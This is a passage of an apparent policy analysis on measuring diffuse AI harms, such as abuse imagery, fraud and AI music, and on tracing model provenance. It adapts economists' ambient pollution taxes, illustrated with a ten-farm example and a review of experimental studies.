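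*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, although the IWF's own annual figure of 4,586 would make the increase 38%. If analysts had spent twice as many hours searching in those six months as in all of 2025, they would have found about 30% fewer images per hour. Fisheries scientists account for search effort by reporting the catch per hour of fishing. A hotline could similarly report images found per hour if it searched a fixed sample of sites for a fixed number of hours each month.

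### Fraud complaints and incident databases

Fraud complaints, such as those collected by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, measure harm more directly because victims report how much money they lost. But many victims never complain, and those who do seldom know whether a person or AI wrote the message that fooled them. Suppose fraud holds steady at 100,000 complaints a year, while news coverage raises the share of victims who suspect AI from 5% to 10%. Recorded AI fraud would double from 5,000 cases to 10,000, even though only victims' beliefs had changed. Reported losses are still a fair indicator of fraud as a whole.

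Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. They rely heavily on press reports, and editors decide which cases qualify. This method suits unusual failures that engineers can learn from but works badly for small, scattered harms, since ten thousand frauds of $200 each may produce no news stories while one faked speech by a politician produces fifty. The number of entries also rises and falls with journalists' interest in AI.

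### AI-written text and AI-made music

Estimates of AI-written text measure output regardless of harm, so a grant application counts as much as a scam. Language models use some words more often than people do, so a statistician can compare a large collection of documents with samples known to be human-written or machine-written. If a word appears in 1% of human documents, 11% of machine-written ones and 3% of the collection, then about 20% of the collection is machine-written. In practice, estimates combine many words. The method doesn't require classifying individual documents, so the result is an ambient measure in the strict sense. However, the estimate drifts as people adopt the words that models overuse and newer models stop using them.

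The streaming service Deezer comes closer to a river gauge because it can check every track uploaded to it. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, typically because bots played them to collect royalties. If that share still held, fraudulent plays of AI music would make up at most about 2.6% of all streams.

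A regulator could thus describe the same service as half AI music or as barely affected by it, depending on whether it measured uploads or streams. Deezer identifies AI music with its own detection software, so better software could raise the count. The count also covers only Deezer's service and includes songs from hosted generators such as Suno as well as any from open models.

### How detector errors distort a total

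Automated counts inherit the mistakes of the detector. Imagine a platform with 1,000,000 items, of which 2%, or 20,000, are both AI-made and harmful. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

| | Items | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-made and harmful | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 29,400 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 47,400 |

Only 38% of the flags are correct, so the platform would be wrong more often than right if it punished everyone the detector flagged. The raw total is also more than twice the true one. Yet a regulator who knows the error rates can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong. Let *f* be the share of items flagged, *c* the share of harmful items the detector catches, and *e* the share of other items it wrongly flags. The true harmful share *p* is then

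*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*c* − *e*) = (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02

A detector that is useless for accusing individuals can therefore still measure an ambient level. But *e* is difficult to know precisely. A regulator would estimate the harmful share at 2.6% if they believed *e* was 2.5%, but at 1.4% if they believed it was 3.5%. Estimating *e* to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require running the detector on about 28,000 items known to be harmless.

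Flag counts also track changes in harm poorly. If harmful items doubled to 40,000, flags would rise only 37%, to 64,800. If harm stayed the same but a new generator reduced the catch rate from 90% to 60%, flags would fall 13%, and a government might credit the drop to a policy that had no effect.

### Why the total can't be charged to open-weight deployers

Even a perfect count of scam messages would combine those written by people with those from closed and open-weight models. Suppose the total is 100 units, of which people produce 60, closed models 30 and open-weight deployments 10. If open-weight deployments then fall to 5 while closed models rise to 40, the total rises to 105. A government that charged open-weight deployers for that increase would penalize them even though they had halved their own harm.

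A water agency can subtract factory discharge from total pollution because factory pipes have meters. AI companies could estimate misuse of closed models from their own logs, though only the misuse they recognise. There is no equivalent record of what people produce without AI. Companies file over 99% of CyberTipline reports, so hotline data, like other evidence of misuse, probably overrepresent closed services. Images that an offender makes on a private machine are usually counted only if they later reach a platform that detects them.

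Police records could help separate the sources. If investigators recorded the software used in 500 randomly chosen cases and 300 involved open-weight models, the estimated share for open-weight models would be 60%, give or take about 4 points. That estimate would cover only the offenders police catch, who may be less careful than the rest.

### Tracing outputs and models to their origin

Provenance methods try to establish where content or a model came from. One such method, the content watermark, hides a statistical pattern in a model's output. For example, the software that chooses each next word may favour a secret half of the vocabulary, so a long text with unusually many of those words probably came from that model. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running an open model can switch this software off.

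Developers can instead build a watermark into the weights, but ordinary changes to the model may erase it. Casper and colleagues cite tests by Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) showing that watermarks could become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging two models, pruning (removing some weights) or quantisation (storing weights less precisely to save memory). Hobbyists make these changes every day, so they could destroy a watermark by accident. Some watermarks resist deliberate removal quite well but remain vulnerable to distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's outputs. Researchers also lack a standard test for realistic combinations of changes, such as quantisation followed by fine-tuning.

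Other methods identify the model itself. A developer can give it a fingerprint, such as an odd reply to a secret prompt or a faint pattern of noise in its weights. Researchers can also test whether two models were trained independently, and they have reconstructed family trees of modified models from the weights alone. Such a tree could show how many models on Hugging Face descend from Qwen, including those whose uploaders don't mention it.

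Casper and colleagues estimate that charting a whole site this way would take millions of comparisons. Checking each new upload against only 100 leading base models would take about 250,000 comparisons a day at this year's rate of uploads. Existing methods mostly assume that each model has a single parent, so they can't place models merged from several. They would also need strengthening against people who disguise a model's origin.

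To use a fingerprint or a family tree, a regulator needs the model's weights or at least a way to send it prompts, and a private deployment offers neither. An investigator looking into a scam letter has only the text, so only a content watermark could link it to a model. Even if the watermark survived, it would usually point to the base model, which thousands of deployers may share. Developers also disclose little about these methods. Casper and colleagues examined technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open models and several image and video generators, and found no mention of provenance methods, although some developers may use them without saying so.

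### What a tax would have to measure

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) describe similar problems in tax policy. They argue that a tax works only if the state can identify the taxable activity, quantify it and link it to the relevant harm. Even a data centre's water use is hard to tax, although utilities already meter it. Officials would have to separate the water used for AI from that used for other computing, and a gallon taken in a dry region does more damage than one taken where water is plentiful. They consider misinformation even harder to tax.

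Governments that can't measure a harm may tax a proxy, something measurable that tends to accompany it. Faivre and Cen warn that a poor proxy undertaxes harmful activity or overtaxes useful activity. One of their examples is a tax on each token that customers buy from hosted AI services. Token purchases would be a bad proxy for harm from scattered deployments, because the tax would charge a hospital that uses a hosted model and miss a scammer who runs a model at home.

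It is also unclear whom to tax. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a developer, and whether it matters that the original weights were open. A tax on all training could discourage useful fine-tuning, while a size threshold would encourage firms to stay just below it.

For harms that nobody can trace to a single deployment, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the unusually high profits of large AI firms. This tax wouldn't require measuring total harm, but as they acknowledge, it puts no price on any particular harm. A person running an open model would pay nothing and have no new reason to take care. The revenue could still pay for better measurement, such as the fixed-effort searches and hand-checked samples that today's counts lack. Faivre and Cen also object to pricing some violations of rights, because a price implies that a certain amount is acceptable.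 The objection is even stronger for abuse imagery, where measurements could guide police budgets but should not be used to set a tolerated level.

### Which harms have a usable gauge

No current count separates the harm from open-weight models on private machines from other AI harm. The judgements below are about AI harm more broadly, and they are inferences from how each count works.

| Harm | Best available gauge | What it can support now |
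| --- | --- | --- |
| Royalty fraud with AI music | Deezer's upload and stream counts | A trend on one service |
| AI-generated child abuse imagery | Labels by hotline staff | A rough trend, if hotlines also publish their search effort |
| Bulk fraud | Complaints and reported losses | A trend in all fraud, without AI's share |
| Crowding between AI agents | Records of the platform they share | A measure of waste on that platform |
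| Sexual deepfakes of adults | Scattered complaints to platforms and police | Individual cases only |
| Bad medical, legal or financial advice | None, since many victims never learn that the advice was wrong | Nothing yet |
| Serious network attacks and weapons | Incident records | Lessons from each case, but no useful trend |

More careful counting could improve the first few rows, but it would do little for rare disasters, because their count stays at zero until the first one happens. After ten years without a disaster, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

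## How does a charge based on total pollution work?

A regulator who can measure the nitrate in a river, but not the runoff from any one farm, can charge every farmer for the total. Each farmer then pays in full for any extra pollution, and so has the same reason to cut back as a factory charged for its metered discharge. Economists took the idea from the theory of teamwork. It works in a simple example, but weather, mistaken beliefs and cooperation among the farmers can all disrupt it.

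### Ten farms on one river

In an invented example, ten identical farms drain into one river. A farm that releases *e* units of fertiliser into the water earns 20*e* − *e*² thousand dollars a year. The formula subtracts *e*² because each extra amount of fertiliser used raises the harvest by less than the one before. Each unit in the river does 12 thousand dollars of damage to the town downstream.

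Without regulation, a farmer keeps adding fertiliser until another unit adds nothing to earnings. An extra unit adds about 20 − 2*e*, which reaches zero at *e* = 10. Each farm then earns 100 and the ten together earn 1,000. Their 100 units do 1,200 of damage, so the farms and the town together would be better off with no farming.

Everyone together does best if each farm stops where another unit of pollution earns it exactly 12, which is the damage that unit does. Solving 20 − 2*e* = 12 gives *e* = 4. Each farm then earns 64, total pollution falls to 40 units, and the farms' combined earnings of 640 exceed the damage of 480 by 160.

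If every farm had a meter, the regulator could charge each farm 12 for every unit it releases. With only a gauge in the river, the regulator can charge every farm 12 for each unit of the total above 40. A farmer who releases one more unit raises the total by one and so pays 12 more, as with a meter. All ten farmers choose to release 4 units, so the total is 40 and nobody pays.

Suppose one farm goes back to releasing 10. The total rises to 46, and each of the ten farms owes 12 × 6 = 72. The table also shows what would happen if the regulator collected only the 72 of extra damage and split it ten ways.

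| | All release 4 | One releases 10, each farm owes 72 | One releases 10, the farms split 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income of the farm that changed | 64 | 28 | 92.8 |
| Income of each other farm | 64 | −8 | 56.8 |
| Extra damage | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| State collects | 0 | 720 | 72 |

Under the full charge, the farm that changed loses 36, so it has no reason to change. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The incentive here is stronger than a Nash equilibrium requires. Even if the other nine farms all released 10, an extra unit would still cost the tenth farm 12, and it would still do best to release 4.

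### Why the farms can't just split the bill

Splitting the 72 among the farms rewards the polluter, even though it seems fairer. The farm that returns to 10 gains 36 in earnings and pays only 7.2. This is free-riding, which means keeping the whole gain from an action while leaving most of the cost to the group. With the bill split, each farm faces a charge of 1.2 a unit instead of 12 and does best by releasing 9.4. If all ten do so, each ends up with about 35, compared with 64 if they had all stayed at 4.

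*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studied this problem among workers whose boss sees only their combined output. "Moral hazard" is the temptation to take less care when others bear the cost or can't observe the effort. A team's budget balances when its members together receive exactly what the team produces. The paper's central result is that under this condition, no way of sharing out the money leads every member to make the efficient effort.

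In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) explains that a worker makes the efficient effort only if an extra dollar of output raises that worker's own pay by a dollar. For ten workers, total pay would have to rise by ten dollars, but the team has only one extra dollar to share. A similar problem arises for the ten farms, with charges in place of pay. Each farm must face a charge of 12 for an extra unit of pollution, so the charges total 120 for a unit that does only 12 of damage.

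That short argument relies on pay changing smoothly with output, but Border also proves the result for rules with sudden jumps. Because nobody knows who shirked, every member's pay has to fall by enough to deter that member from shirking, and a small fall in output is never large enough to account for all those cuts.

A team can avoid the problem by giving up budget balance. It might pay each worker an agreed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. No worker then gains by shirking alone, but if output falls short, the team must give it to an outsider or throw it away. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who are separate from the workers.

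The outsider also creates problems. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, pointed out that after a bad result every worker would like to cancel the contract and share what there is, while the outsider profits from the failure. In the ten-farm example, the outsider is the government, which collects 720 when damage rises by 72. A government short of money might therefore not mind if farms missed the target.

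Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* shows that an efficient scheme can also balance the budget if the regulator measures enough different things. The number of separate measurements must exceed the total number of choices made by all members, divided by one less than the number of members. For ten farms with one choice each, that threshold is 10/9, so two measurements would suffice. This holds for almost all ways in which farms could affect the readings, but not if every farm's runoff moves both readings in lockstep.

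### Segerson's formula

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, brought Holmstrom's solution to farm runoff, in a paper that reached a journal in 1988. Each farm pays *T*, where

*T* = *t*(*x* − *X*) + *k* if *x* is above *X*

*T* = *t*(*x* − *X*) if *x* is at or below *X*

The symbols mean:

- *x*: the total that the regulator measures in the river
- *X*: the target for that total
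- *t*: the charge for each unit above the target, and the payment to each farm for each unit below it
- *k*: a fixed penalty for missing the target, by however little

To see why this works, take *k* = 0 and write out one farm's income, with *e*₁ to *e*₁₀ for the ten farms' runoff:

20*e*₁ − *e*₁² − *t*(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₁₀ − *X*)

One more unit of runoff from the first farm changes its income by 20 − 2*e*₁ − *t* and is worth 20 − 2*e*₁ − 12 to society as a whole. The two are equal when *t* = 12. The other farms' runoff affects the size of the farmer's bill but not the gain from polluting a little more, so the farmer doesn't need to guess what the neighbours will do. The target *X* also affects only the size of the bill, so the regulator can use it to raise or lower everybody's bill without changing anyone's incentive.

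Segerson saw no reason for a government to balance this budget, since a tax needn't raise exactly the cost of the damage. The scheme also lets farmers choose the cheapest way to reduce runoff on their own land, unlike a rule that prescribes one method for everyone. A tax on soil loss can target the wrong fields, because those that lose the most soil don't always pollute the river most.

The scheme can punish the innocent. Nine farmers who did everything right each go from 64 to −8 because of a tenth. In equilibrium, the threat of the charge should prevent this by keeping all ten at 4, but that defence is weak if anyone ever makes a mistake, and it doesn't help a farmer whose neighbour is reckless or bankrupt. Segerson acknowledged that a scheme with only *t* or only *k* can't reward farmers who do more than their share. Combining *t* and *k*, with different rates for different farms, could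 reward them, but a court might treat unequal rates as unlawful taxation.

### Wet years and dry years

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a wet year adds 10 units to the total while a dry year subtracts 10. Under the formula, each farm pays 120 in a wet year and receives 120 in a dry one. An extra unit of runoff still costs the farm 12 in either case, so each farm still releases 4, and its payments average zero.

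A government may not want to pay ten farms a total of 1,200 for a dry spring. If it keeps the charge but drops the payments, an extra unit of runoff costs a farm nothing in years when the total stays below 40. Each farm then raises its runoff to 5, which brings even the dry-year total to 40. Segerson's 2022 review notes that uncertainty changes the correct rate in such schemes. Here the regulator would have to double the rate to 24 to bring each farm back to 4. Each farm would then pay 240 in wet years and nothing in dry ones, an average of 120 against earnings of 64.

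Larger groups make these swings much worse. With 1,000 such farms and a target of 4,000 units, weather that raised the total by 5% would add 200 units, and every farm would owe 2,400. The incentive to cut one unit would be the same as before, but a farmer could reasonably see the bill as a matter of luck. Segerson suggested adjusting the target by season and keeping a running account, so that credits from good periods cancel charges from bad ones. A target that rises and falls with rainfall would also reduce the swings.

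Weather also changes how a fixed penalty works. When luck partly decides whether the group meets its target, a farmer who cuts one unit of pollution lowers the chance of a penalty but doesn't remove it. The right penalty equals the cost of cutting one more unit divided by the resulting increase in the chance of meeting the target. If that increase is 5 percentage points and the cost is 12, then *k* = 12 / 0.05 = 240. Farmers also gain from watching the forecast, since fertiliser spread just before a storm is more likely to push the group over its target.

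### What farmers believe, and what else they can change

A charge on the total changes a farmer's behavior only if the farmer believes that the farm's runoff affects the total. Cabe and Herriges (1990), in *The Regulation of Heterogenous Non-Point Sources of Pollution Under Imperfect Information*, concluded that the charge's success depends on whether the regulator can learn what farmers believe and perhaps change it. A farmer who thinks that only half the farm's runoff reaches the gauge will act as if the rate were 6 instead of 12 and release 7 units. If all of the runoff actually reaches the gauge, the total is 43 and each of the ten farms pays 36.

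The regulator could raise that farmer's rate to 24, but only if it knew about the mistake. Otherwise it could study how water moves through the area and publish the results. Cabe and Herriges argued that it may be worth gathering such information only for "problem" zones. Research can't help when a person's real effect is too small to notice. *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) gives the example of car exhaust, where each of many thousands of drivers can reasonably treat the total as fixed.

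The example also gives farmers only one decision, how much to release, whereas real farmers make several. Horan, Shortle and Abler (1998), in *Ambient taxes when polluters have multiple choices*, examined how this affects the design of the charge. A single rate can fail when damage rises faster than pollution, because some measures work best when the river is most polluted.

Suppose a unit of pollution does 4 of damage in a dry year and 20 in a wet one, for an average of 12. A grass strip costs a farmer 40 a year and stops 5 units, but only in wet years. It prevents 100 of damage every other year, or 50 a year on average, so it is worth planting. But if the charge is a flat 12 per unit, the strip saves the farmer only 60 every other year, or 30 a year on average, so the farmer doesn't plant it.

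The regulator can fix this by charging 20 in wet years and 4 in dry ones. In 1998, Hansen proposed a similar fix, charging each farmer for the total damage, so that the charge for an extra unit of pollution rises automatically when the river is in a bad state. Both fixes require the regulator to know how damage changes with conditions, and neither fully solves the problem of farmers who dislike risk.

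### Farmers who cooperate too well

All of this assumes that farmers decide separately. If they agree on a plan, the formula can pay them to cut runoff too much. Each unit below the target earns every farm 12, or 120 for the group, while cutting a unit never costs a farm more than 20. The ten farmers would therefore cut their runoff to zero. Each would lose all 64 of earnings but receive 480, and the state would pay 4,800 to prevent 480 of damage.

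Ending the payments for low pollution removes this temptation, at least when weather doesn't affect the total. If the charge applies only above 40, farms that stay at 40 pay nothing and can't gain by agreeing to go lower. Segerson's review recommends setting the target at the efficient total for this reason. A fixed penalty for exceeding the same total also works, because nobody pays it when the group complies.

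Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, studied how cooperation among polluters can help the regulator. Farmers who decide together already consider what each one's runoff costs the other nine, so a rate of 1.2 per farm has the same effect on them as a rate of 12 has on farmers who decide alone. The lower rate also reduces risk, since a wet year would cost each farm 12 instead of 120. But the regulator usually can't tell whether neighbours cooperate, and a rate of 1.2 would hardly restrain farmers who don't.

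They proposed letting each group choose between a low charge on its total pollution and an individual charge with meters. In the ten-farm example, each farm might pay either 1.2 per unit of the group's total, with no target, or 12 per unit of its own metered pollution. A cooperating group would release 4 per farm and keep 16 each under both, so a small discount would lead it to choose the low charge. A group that didn't cooperate would choose meters, because each farm would keep 16 with them but lose about 13 under the low charge. The state would have to pay for meters only where farmers didn't cooperate.

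### When everyone expects failure

The simplest version is a fixed penalty with no charge per unit. If the total exceeds 40, every farm pays 50, and otherwise nobody pays. When all ten farms release 4, a farm that returns to 10 alone gains 36 in earnings but pays 50, so all ten releasing 4 is a Nash equilibrium.

It is also an equilibrium for all ten farms to release 10 each. The total is then 100, and no farm can bring it down to 40 alone, so a farm that cuts back loses earnings and still pays the penalty. Each farm ends up with 50 instead of the 64 it could have had. The outcome depends on what the farmers expect of one another, which the regulator can't choose.

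The group can also meet the target wastefully. If five farms release 3 and the other five release 5, the total is 40 and no farm wants to change, but together they earn 630 instead of 640. The loss could be larger if the farms differed more. A charge per unit avoids both problems in this example because its size doesn't depend on whether the group has already missed the target.

### How large the bill is, and who stays in business

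Without a target in the formula, each farm would pay 12 on each of its 40 units, or 480 in total, while earning only 64. A fixed refund could cancel this burden, but Karp doubted that farmers would always trust the government to pay it. If pollution turned out unexpectedly low, the government would be paying out more than it had planned and might change its mind.

Karp also argued that the burden may partly cure itself if the rate moves. Suppose it rises each year by an amount *α* for every unit above the target and falls by the same amount for every unit below it. Farmers who understand this will hold pollution down to keep the future rate low. They have ten times as much reason to do so when each pays on the whole total as when each pays on a metered tenth of it. If *r* is the yearly rate at which farmers discount future money, the rates in the ten-farm example settle at

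charge on the total: 12 − 40*α*/*r*

metered charge: 12 − 4*α*/*r*

With *r* at 5% and *α* at 0.01, the charge on the total settles at 4, and each farm pays 160 a year, compared with about 45 with meters. If *α* is 0.0145, the charge settles at 0.4, and each farm pays 16, compared with about 43 with meters. Farmers would then prefer that the regulator had no meters. This result is sensitive to *α* and holds only if farmers plan far ahead and correctly predict how the rate will move.

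The size of the charge also affects how many farms stay open. Farmers can't refuse the charge, but as Segerson noted, they can give up farming, so a charge that is too large can leave too few farms and one that is too small can leave too many. With the target at 40, for example, a farm pays nothing although its 4 units do 48 of damage. Such a farm would keep 34 after yearly overheads of 30 and stay open, even though society would be 14 better off if it closed.

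Lowering the target to 36 fixes this. Each farm still releases 4 but now pays 12 × 4 = 48, which equals the damage it does. The farm with high overheads therefore closes. If every farm behaves as expected, the state collects 480, the same as the total damage. If one farm then returned to 10, all ten would owe 120, and the state would collect 1,200 for 552 of damage. The regulator must also revise the target whenever a farm opens or closes. With nine farms left, the target would have to be 32.

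### Fining one farm at random

In 1991 Anastasios Xepapadeas proposed a scheme meant to keep the budget in balance. According to *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpízar, Requate and Schram, 2004), the regulator subsidises farms for reducing pollution. If total pollution is too high, it picks one farm at random, fines it whether or not it was to blame, and shares the money among the others.

A random fine gives the right incentive if the state keeps the money. Suppose the total reaches 46 and the state fines one farm 720. Each farm has a one in ten chance of being fined, so it pays 72 on average, the same as under the charge on everyone. A farm that returned to 10 could expect 28 instead of 64.

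Returning the money to the other farms undoes this. After the state keeps 72 for the extra damage, 648 remains, or 72 for each of the other nine farms. The farm that returned to 10 has a 10% chance of ending with −620 and a 90% chance of ending with 172. The average is 92.8, the same as if the farms split the bill. Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren (1992), in *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms*, showed that Xepapadeas's scheme can't work when farmers care only about average income, which follows from Holmstrom's result. It can work if they dislike risk enough, because a cautious farmer may prefer a certain 64 to a gamble that could lose 620.

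Rasmusen had already compared two lotteries of this kind for teams of workers. In the "scapegoat" lottery, one member pays and the rest gain. In the "massacre" lottery, everyone pays except one member, who collects the money. Suppose no farm can pay more than 100. A farm that returns to 10 has a 90% chance of about 103 under the scapegoat lottery or a 10% chance of 928 under the massacre, and otherwise gets nothing. Both average 92.8, but a cautious farmer is much more likely to prefer a guaranteed 64 to the massacre than to the scapegoat lottery. Rasmusen proved that the massacre can produce the efficient result in such a team if any budget-balanced scheme can.

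The unfairness objection is strongest against these lotteries. Rasmusen allowed that people may find random punishment morally distressing, but compared it with contests in which luck helps decide who wins. A practical weakness is that, between the bad reading and the draw, every member would rather cancel the lottery. The draw therefore has to happen immediately and automatically, after which the winners will refuse to cancel it.

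### A voluntary target backed by a threat

A regulator might prefer to keep the charge in reserve. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, modelled a government that announces a target and lets farmers meet it however they like. The government pays for the studies it needs to set the right charge only if farmers miss the target, and then imposes the charge permanently from the next year.

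The details of the threat matter, even for a single farmer. If the later charge applied only above the target, a farm could release 10 in the first year, earn 100, then drop to 4 and never pay. Delay would gain it 36. Segerson and Wu therefore separate the target from a lower cutoff, above which the charge applies once the government has imposed it. Meeting the target at once is worthwhile if

cutoff ≤ target − *r* × *C* / *t*

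where *C* is the yearly cost of complying, here 36. With *r* at 5%, the cutoff must be at least 0.05 × 36 / 12 = 0.15 below the target, or 39.85. A farm that delayed would then pay 1.8 a year for ever, and at a 5% discount rate those payments are worth 36 today, just enough to cancel the gain.

With ten farms, two problems return. If each farmer expects the others to do nothing, none can meet the target alone, so all release 10 units and wait for the charge. A lower cutoff makes farmers more afraid of the charge, but it also makes some of them willing to do other farmers' share of the cutting. For example, with a cutoff of 38, nine farms would cut to 3⅓ units each while the tenth stayed at 10. The nine would resent this, but failure would cost them more. Total pollution would be 40 units, and the ten farms would earn 600 together instead of 640.

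Both problems disappear if the government can also apply the charge to the first year, with the cutoff equal to the target. To the farmers this is the same as having the charge from the start, so all release 4. But Segerson and Wu acknowledge that most taxes can't apply retroactively. The government could get the same results by threatening to cut farm subsidies instead of imposing a charge. In every version, farmers must believe that after a failure the government will pay for the studies and act on them.

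### What the regulator must know

The regulator never needs to know what any one farm releases or how it farms. According to Segerson, it does need to know the cost of reducing pollution, the damage pollution does, and how each farm's efforts affect the total, which would take a detailed model of the watershed to estimate. The other requirements in the table follow from the example, in which the charge applies only above the target.

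| The regulator must know | Result of a mistake with ten farms |
| --- | --- |
| The true total, apart from weather and natural pollution | A gauge that reads 5 units too high costs each innocent farm 60 |
| The damage per unit | At a rate of 8 instead of 12, each farm releases 6 |
| The efficient total, which depends on farms' costs | With a target of 50, each farm releases 5; with a target of 30, each releases 4 but pays 120 |
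| Who is in the group | An eleventh farm that nobody has registered releases 10, and each of the ten pays 120 |
| How much each farm can pay | If no farm can pay more than 30, returning to 10 is profitable again |

Because each unit of pollution causes damage of 12, the regulator can set the rate from that figure without knowing what farms earn. It still needs to know their costs to choose a sensible target or set any fixed penalty. Listing the member farms is easy, but listing people who run AI models on their own computers is much harder.

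## How well have group incentives worked in experiments and on farms?

In laboratory experiments, a charge on total pollution usually brings a small group close to its target, although some members cut too much and others too little. Pollution also fell sharply in two American farming areas that used group incentives. But regulators and farmers there took other measures at the same time, and the incentives may explain only a small part of the fall.

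### Groups hit the target while individuals miss it

Economists test these schemes by paying volunteers to act as polluters. Each person picks a number, and a higher number earns that person more but adds to the group's total. The experimenter then charges everyone according to the total.

Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, tested four such schemes on groups of six. Some schemes used fixed penalties and others used a charge per unit. In one design, each person could choose any number up to 100, so a group that faced no charge would total 600. The target for the group's total was 150. Every member paid 0.3 for each unit the total was above the target and received 0.3 for each unit it was below, which made 25 the most profitable choice for each person whatever the others did. Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under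 Differing Information Conditions*, found that groups whose members knew one another's payoffs averaged a total of 158.

None of the four schemes made every individual comply, so people who chose the right number could still owe heavy fines. In a separate analysis of individual choices, Spraggon (2002) found that about 67% of people acted as if to maximise their own earnings. Another 28% seemed to have other aims, and 6% chose at random.

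A group can reach its target at a higher cost than necessary, so economists also measure efficiency, the share of the possible gain to society that the group achieves. Efficiency is 0% if everyone pollutes as they would without regulation and 100% if everyone makes the choice that is best for society. Suppose three members can choose up to 125 and the other three up to 75. In Spraggon's design, the cheapest way to reach a total of 150 is for the first three to choose 50 each and the others 0. If all six chose 25, the total would still be 150, but efficiency would be 89%.

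Unequal groups of this kind averaged 170 when members knew one another's payoffs. When members knew neither the payoffs nor how many people were in the group, the average was 197, which is 31% above the target. Groups of identical members with equally little information averaged 151. Spraggon ran only three sessions for each condition and used two universities, so these differences are uncertain. The unequal groups with the least information most closely resemble scattered polluters, and they did worst, although they still cut pollution by two-thirds.

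Suter, Vossler and Poe (2009) found in *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* that, under a charge on total pollution, changing the mix of large and small firms sometimes improved and sometimes worsened groups' decisions. In theory, the size of each polluter shouldn't affect how well such a charge works.

### Why a charge per unit usually beats a fixed fine

The main weakness of fixed fines is that a group may expect to fail and so not try. This had already shown up in experiments reviewed in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2006). Schemes with a second equilibrium in which nobody cut pollution were significantly less efficient than schemes with a single equilibrium. *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005) reported a similar ranking. In that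 experiment, a charge on total pollution and a tax on inputs were both very efficient and reliable, while a fixed group fine was only fairly efficient and reliable.

Alpízar and colleagues tested fixed fines on 32 managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which pollute rivers with the water used to peel and wash the fruit, and on 74 students. Participants played in pairs, and each player could cut pollution by up to three units. The best outcome was for both to cut two. The pair shared a subsidy for the units they cut, but if they cut fewer than four in total, they also shared a fine of 34.

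When this was the first scheme they played, pairs of managers reached the best outcome only 25% of the time and pairs of students 35%. These poor results partly reflect a fine that was barely large enough. If the partner cut two units, a player earned 74 by cutting two and 72 by cutting one, so the second cut gained 2. If the partner cut only one, the player earned 32 by cutting two and 47 by cutting one, so the second cut lost 15. A player choosing between one unit and two therefore needed to be at least 88% sure that the partner would cut two. Doubling the fine would have lowered that figure to 44%.

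Alpízar and colleagues also tried fining one player at random, with the same average cost. Experience mattered more than the type of fine:

| Share of pairs at the best outcome | Played first | Played second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers | 25% (shared fine) | 60% (random fine) |
| Students, first group | 35% (shared fine) | 47% (random fine) |
| Students, second group | 36% (random fine) | 59% (shared fine) |

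Their statistical comparison of the two schemes seems to contain an error. It lists 105 outcomes, but 16 pairs of students playing five rounds could produce only 80. The percentages above come from the round-by-round results, which support the same conclusion.

When managers missed the best outcome, they were about as likely to cut too much as too little, whereas students mostly cut too little. Every manager who paid a random fine cut more afterwards, as did about half of the students who paid one. Experiments on students may therefore underestimate how carefully a business would respond. Some participants told the researchers privately that the random fine was unfair.

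### Why studies disagree about subsidies

Spraggon's groups came within 6% of the target under a scheme that also paid them for going below it. But Cochard and colleagues found that such payments had very unreliable results and left society worse off than no regulation.

Differences in design may explain the disagreement. In Cochard and colleagues' experiment, the pollution also harmed the polluters, which gave them another reason to reduce the total. It also matters how much society loses when polluters cut too much. If all six of Spraggon's participants had cut to zero, each would have earned 50 instead of 13.75, so they had a strong incentive to cut too much. But by Spraggon's formula, society would still have received 89% of the possible gain. Excessive cuts could therefore hardly have made the scheme look bad in that experiment, but they could be disastrous where the last few units are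 very expensive to cut.

People are more tempted to cut pollution too far when they can talk to each other. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, tested two charges on total pollution. Groups that couldn't communicate polluted at close to the best level for society, but groups that could polluted well below it. Suter and colleagues showed that a regulator could correct this by changing the size of the charge.

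### What happens as groups grow

Millock and Salanié's low charge for cooperating groups is the full rate divided by the number of members. Suter and colleagues called this the average Pigouvian tax and found that it worked about as well as the full charge in groups of six whose members could talk to each other.

But the divided charge relies on cooperation, which may be harder in a larger group. *Is the "average Pigouvian tax" robust to the size of the group* (Sarr, Bchir and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 160 students in Strasbourg. The students played in eight groups of four and sixteen groups of eight, and could talk within their group before every fourth round. Half of the larger groups had lower damage per unit and therefore a lower charge.

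| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 8, lower damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage per unit | 52 | 52 | 32 |
| Charge per unit, for each member | 13 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Best choice for society | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Choice if everyone acts selfishly | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Average choice | 8.6 | 10.6 | 13.7 |
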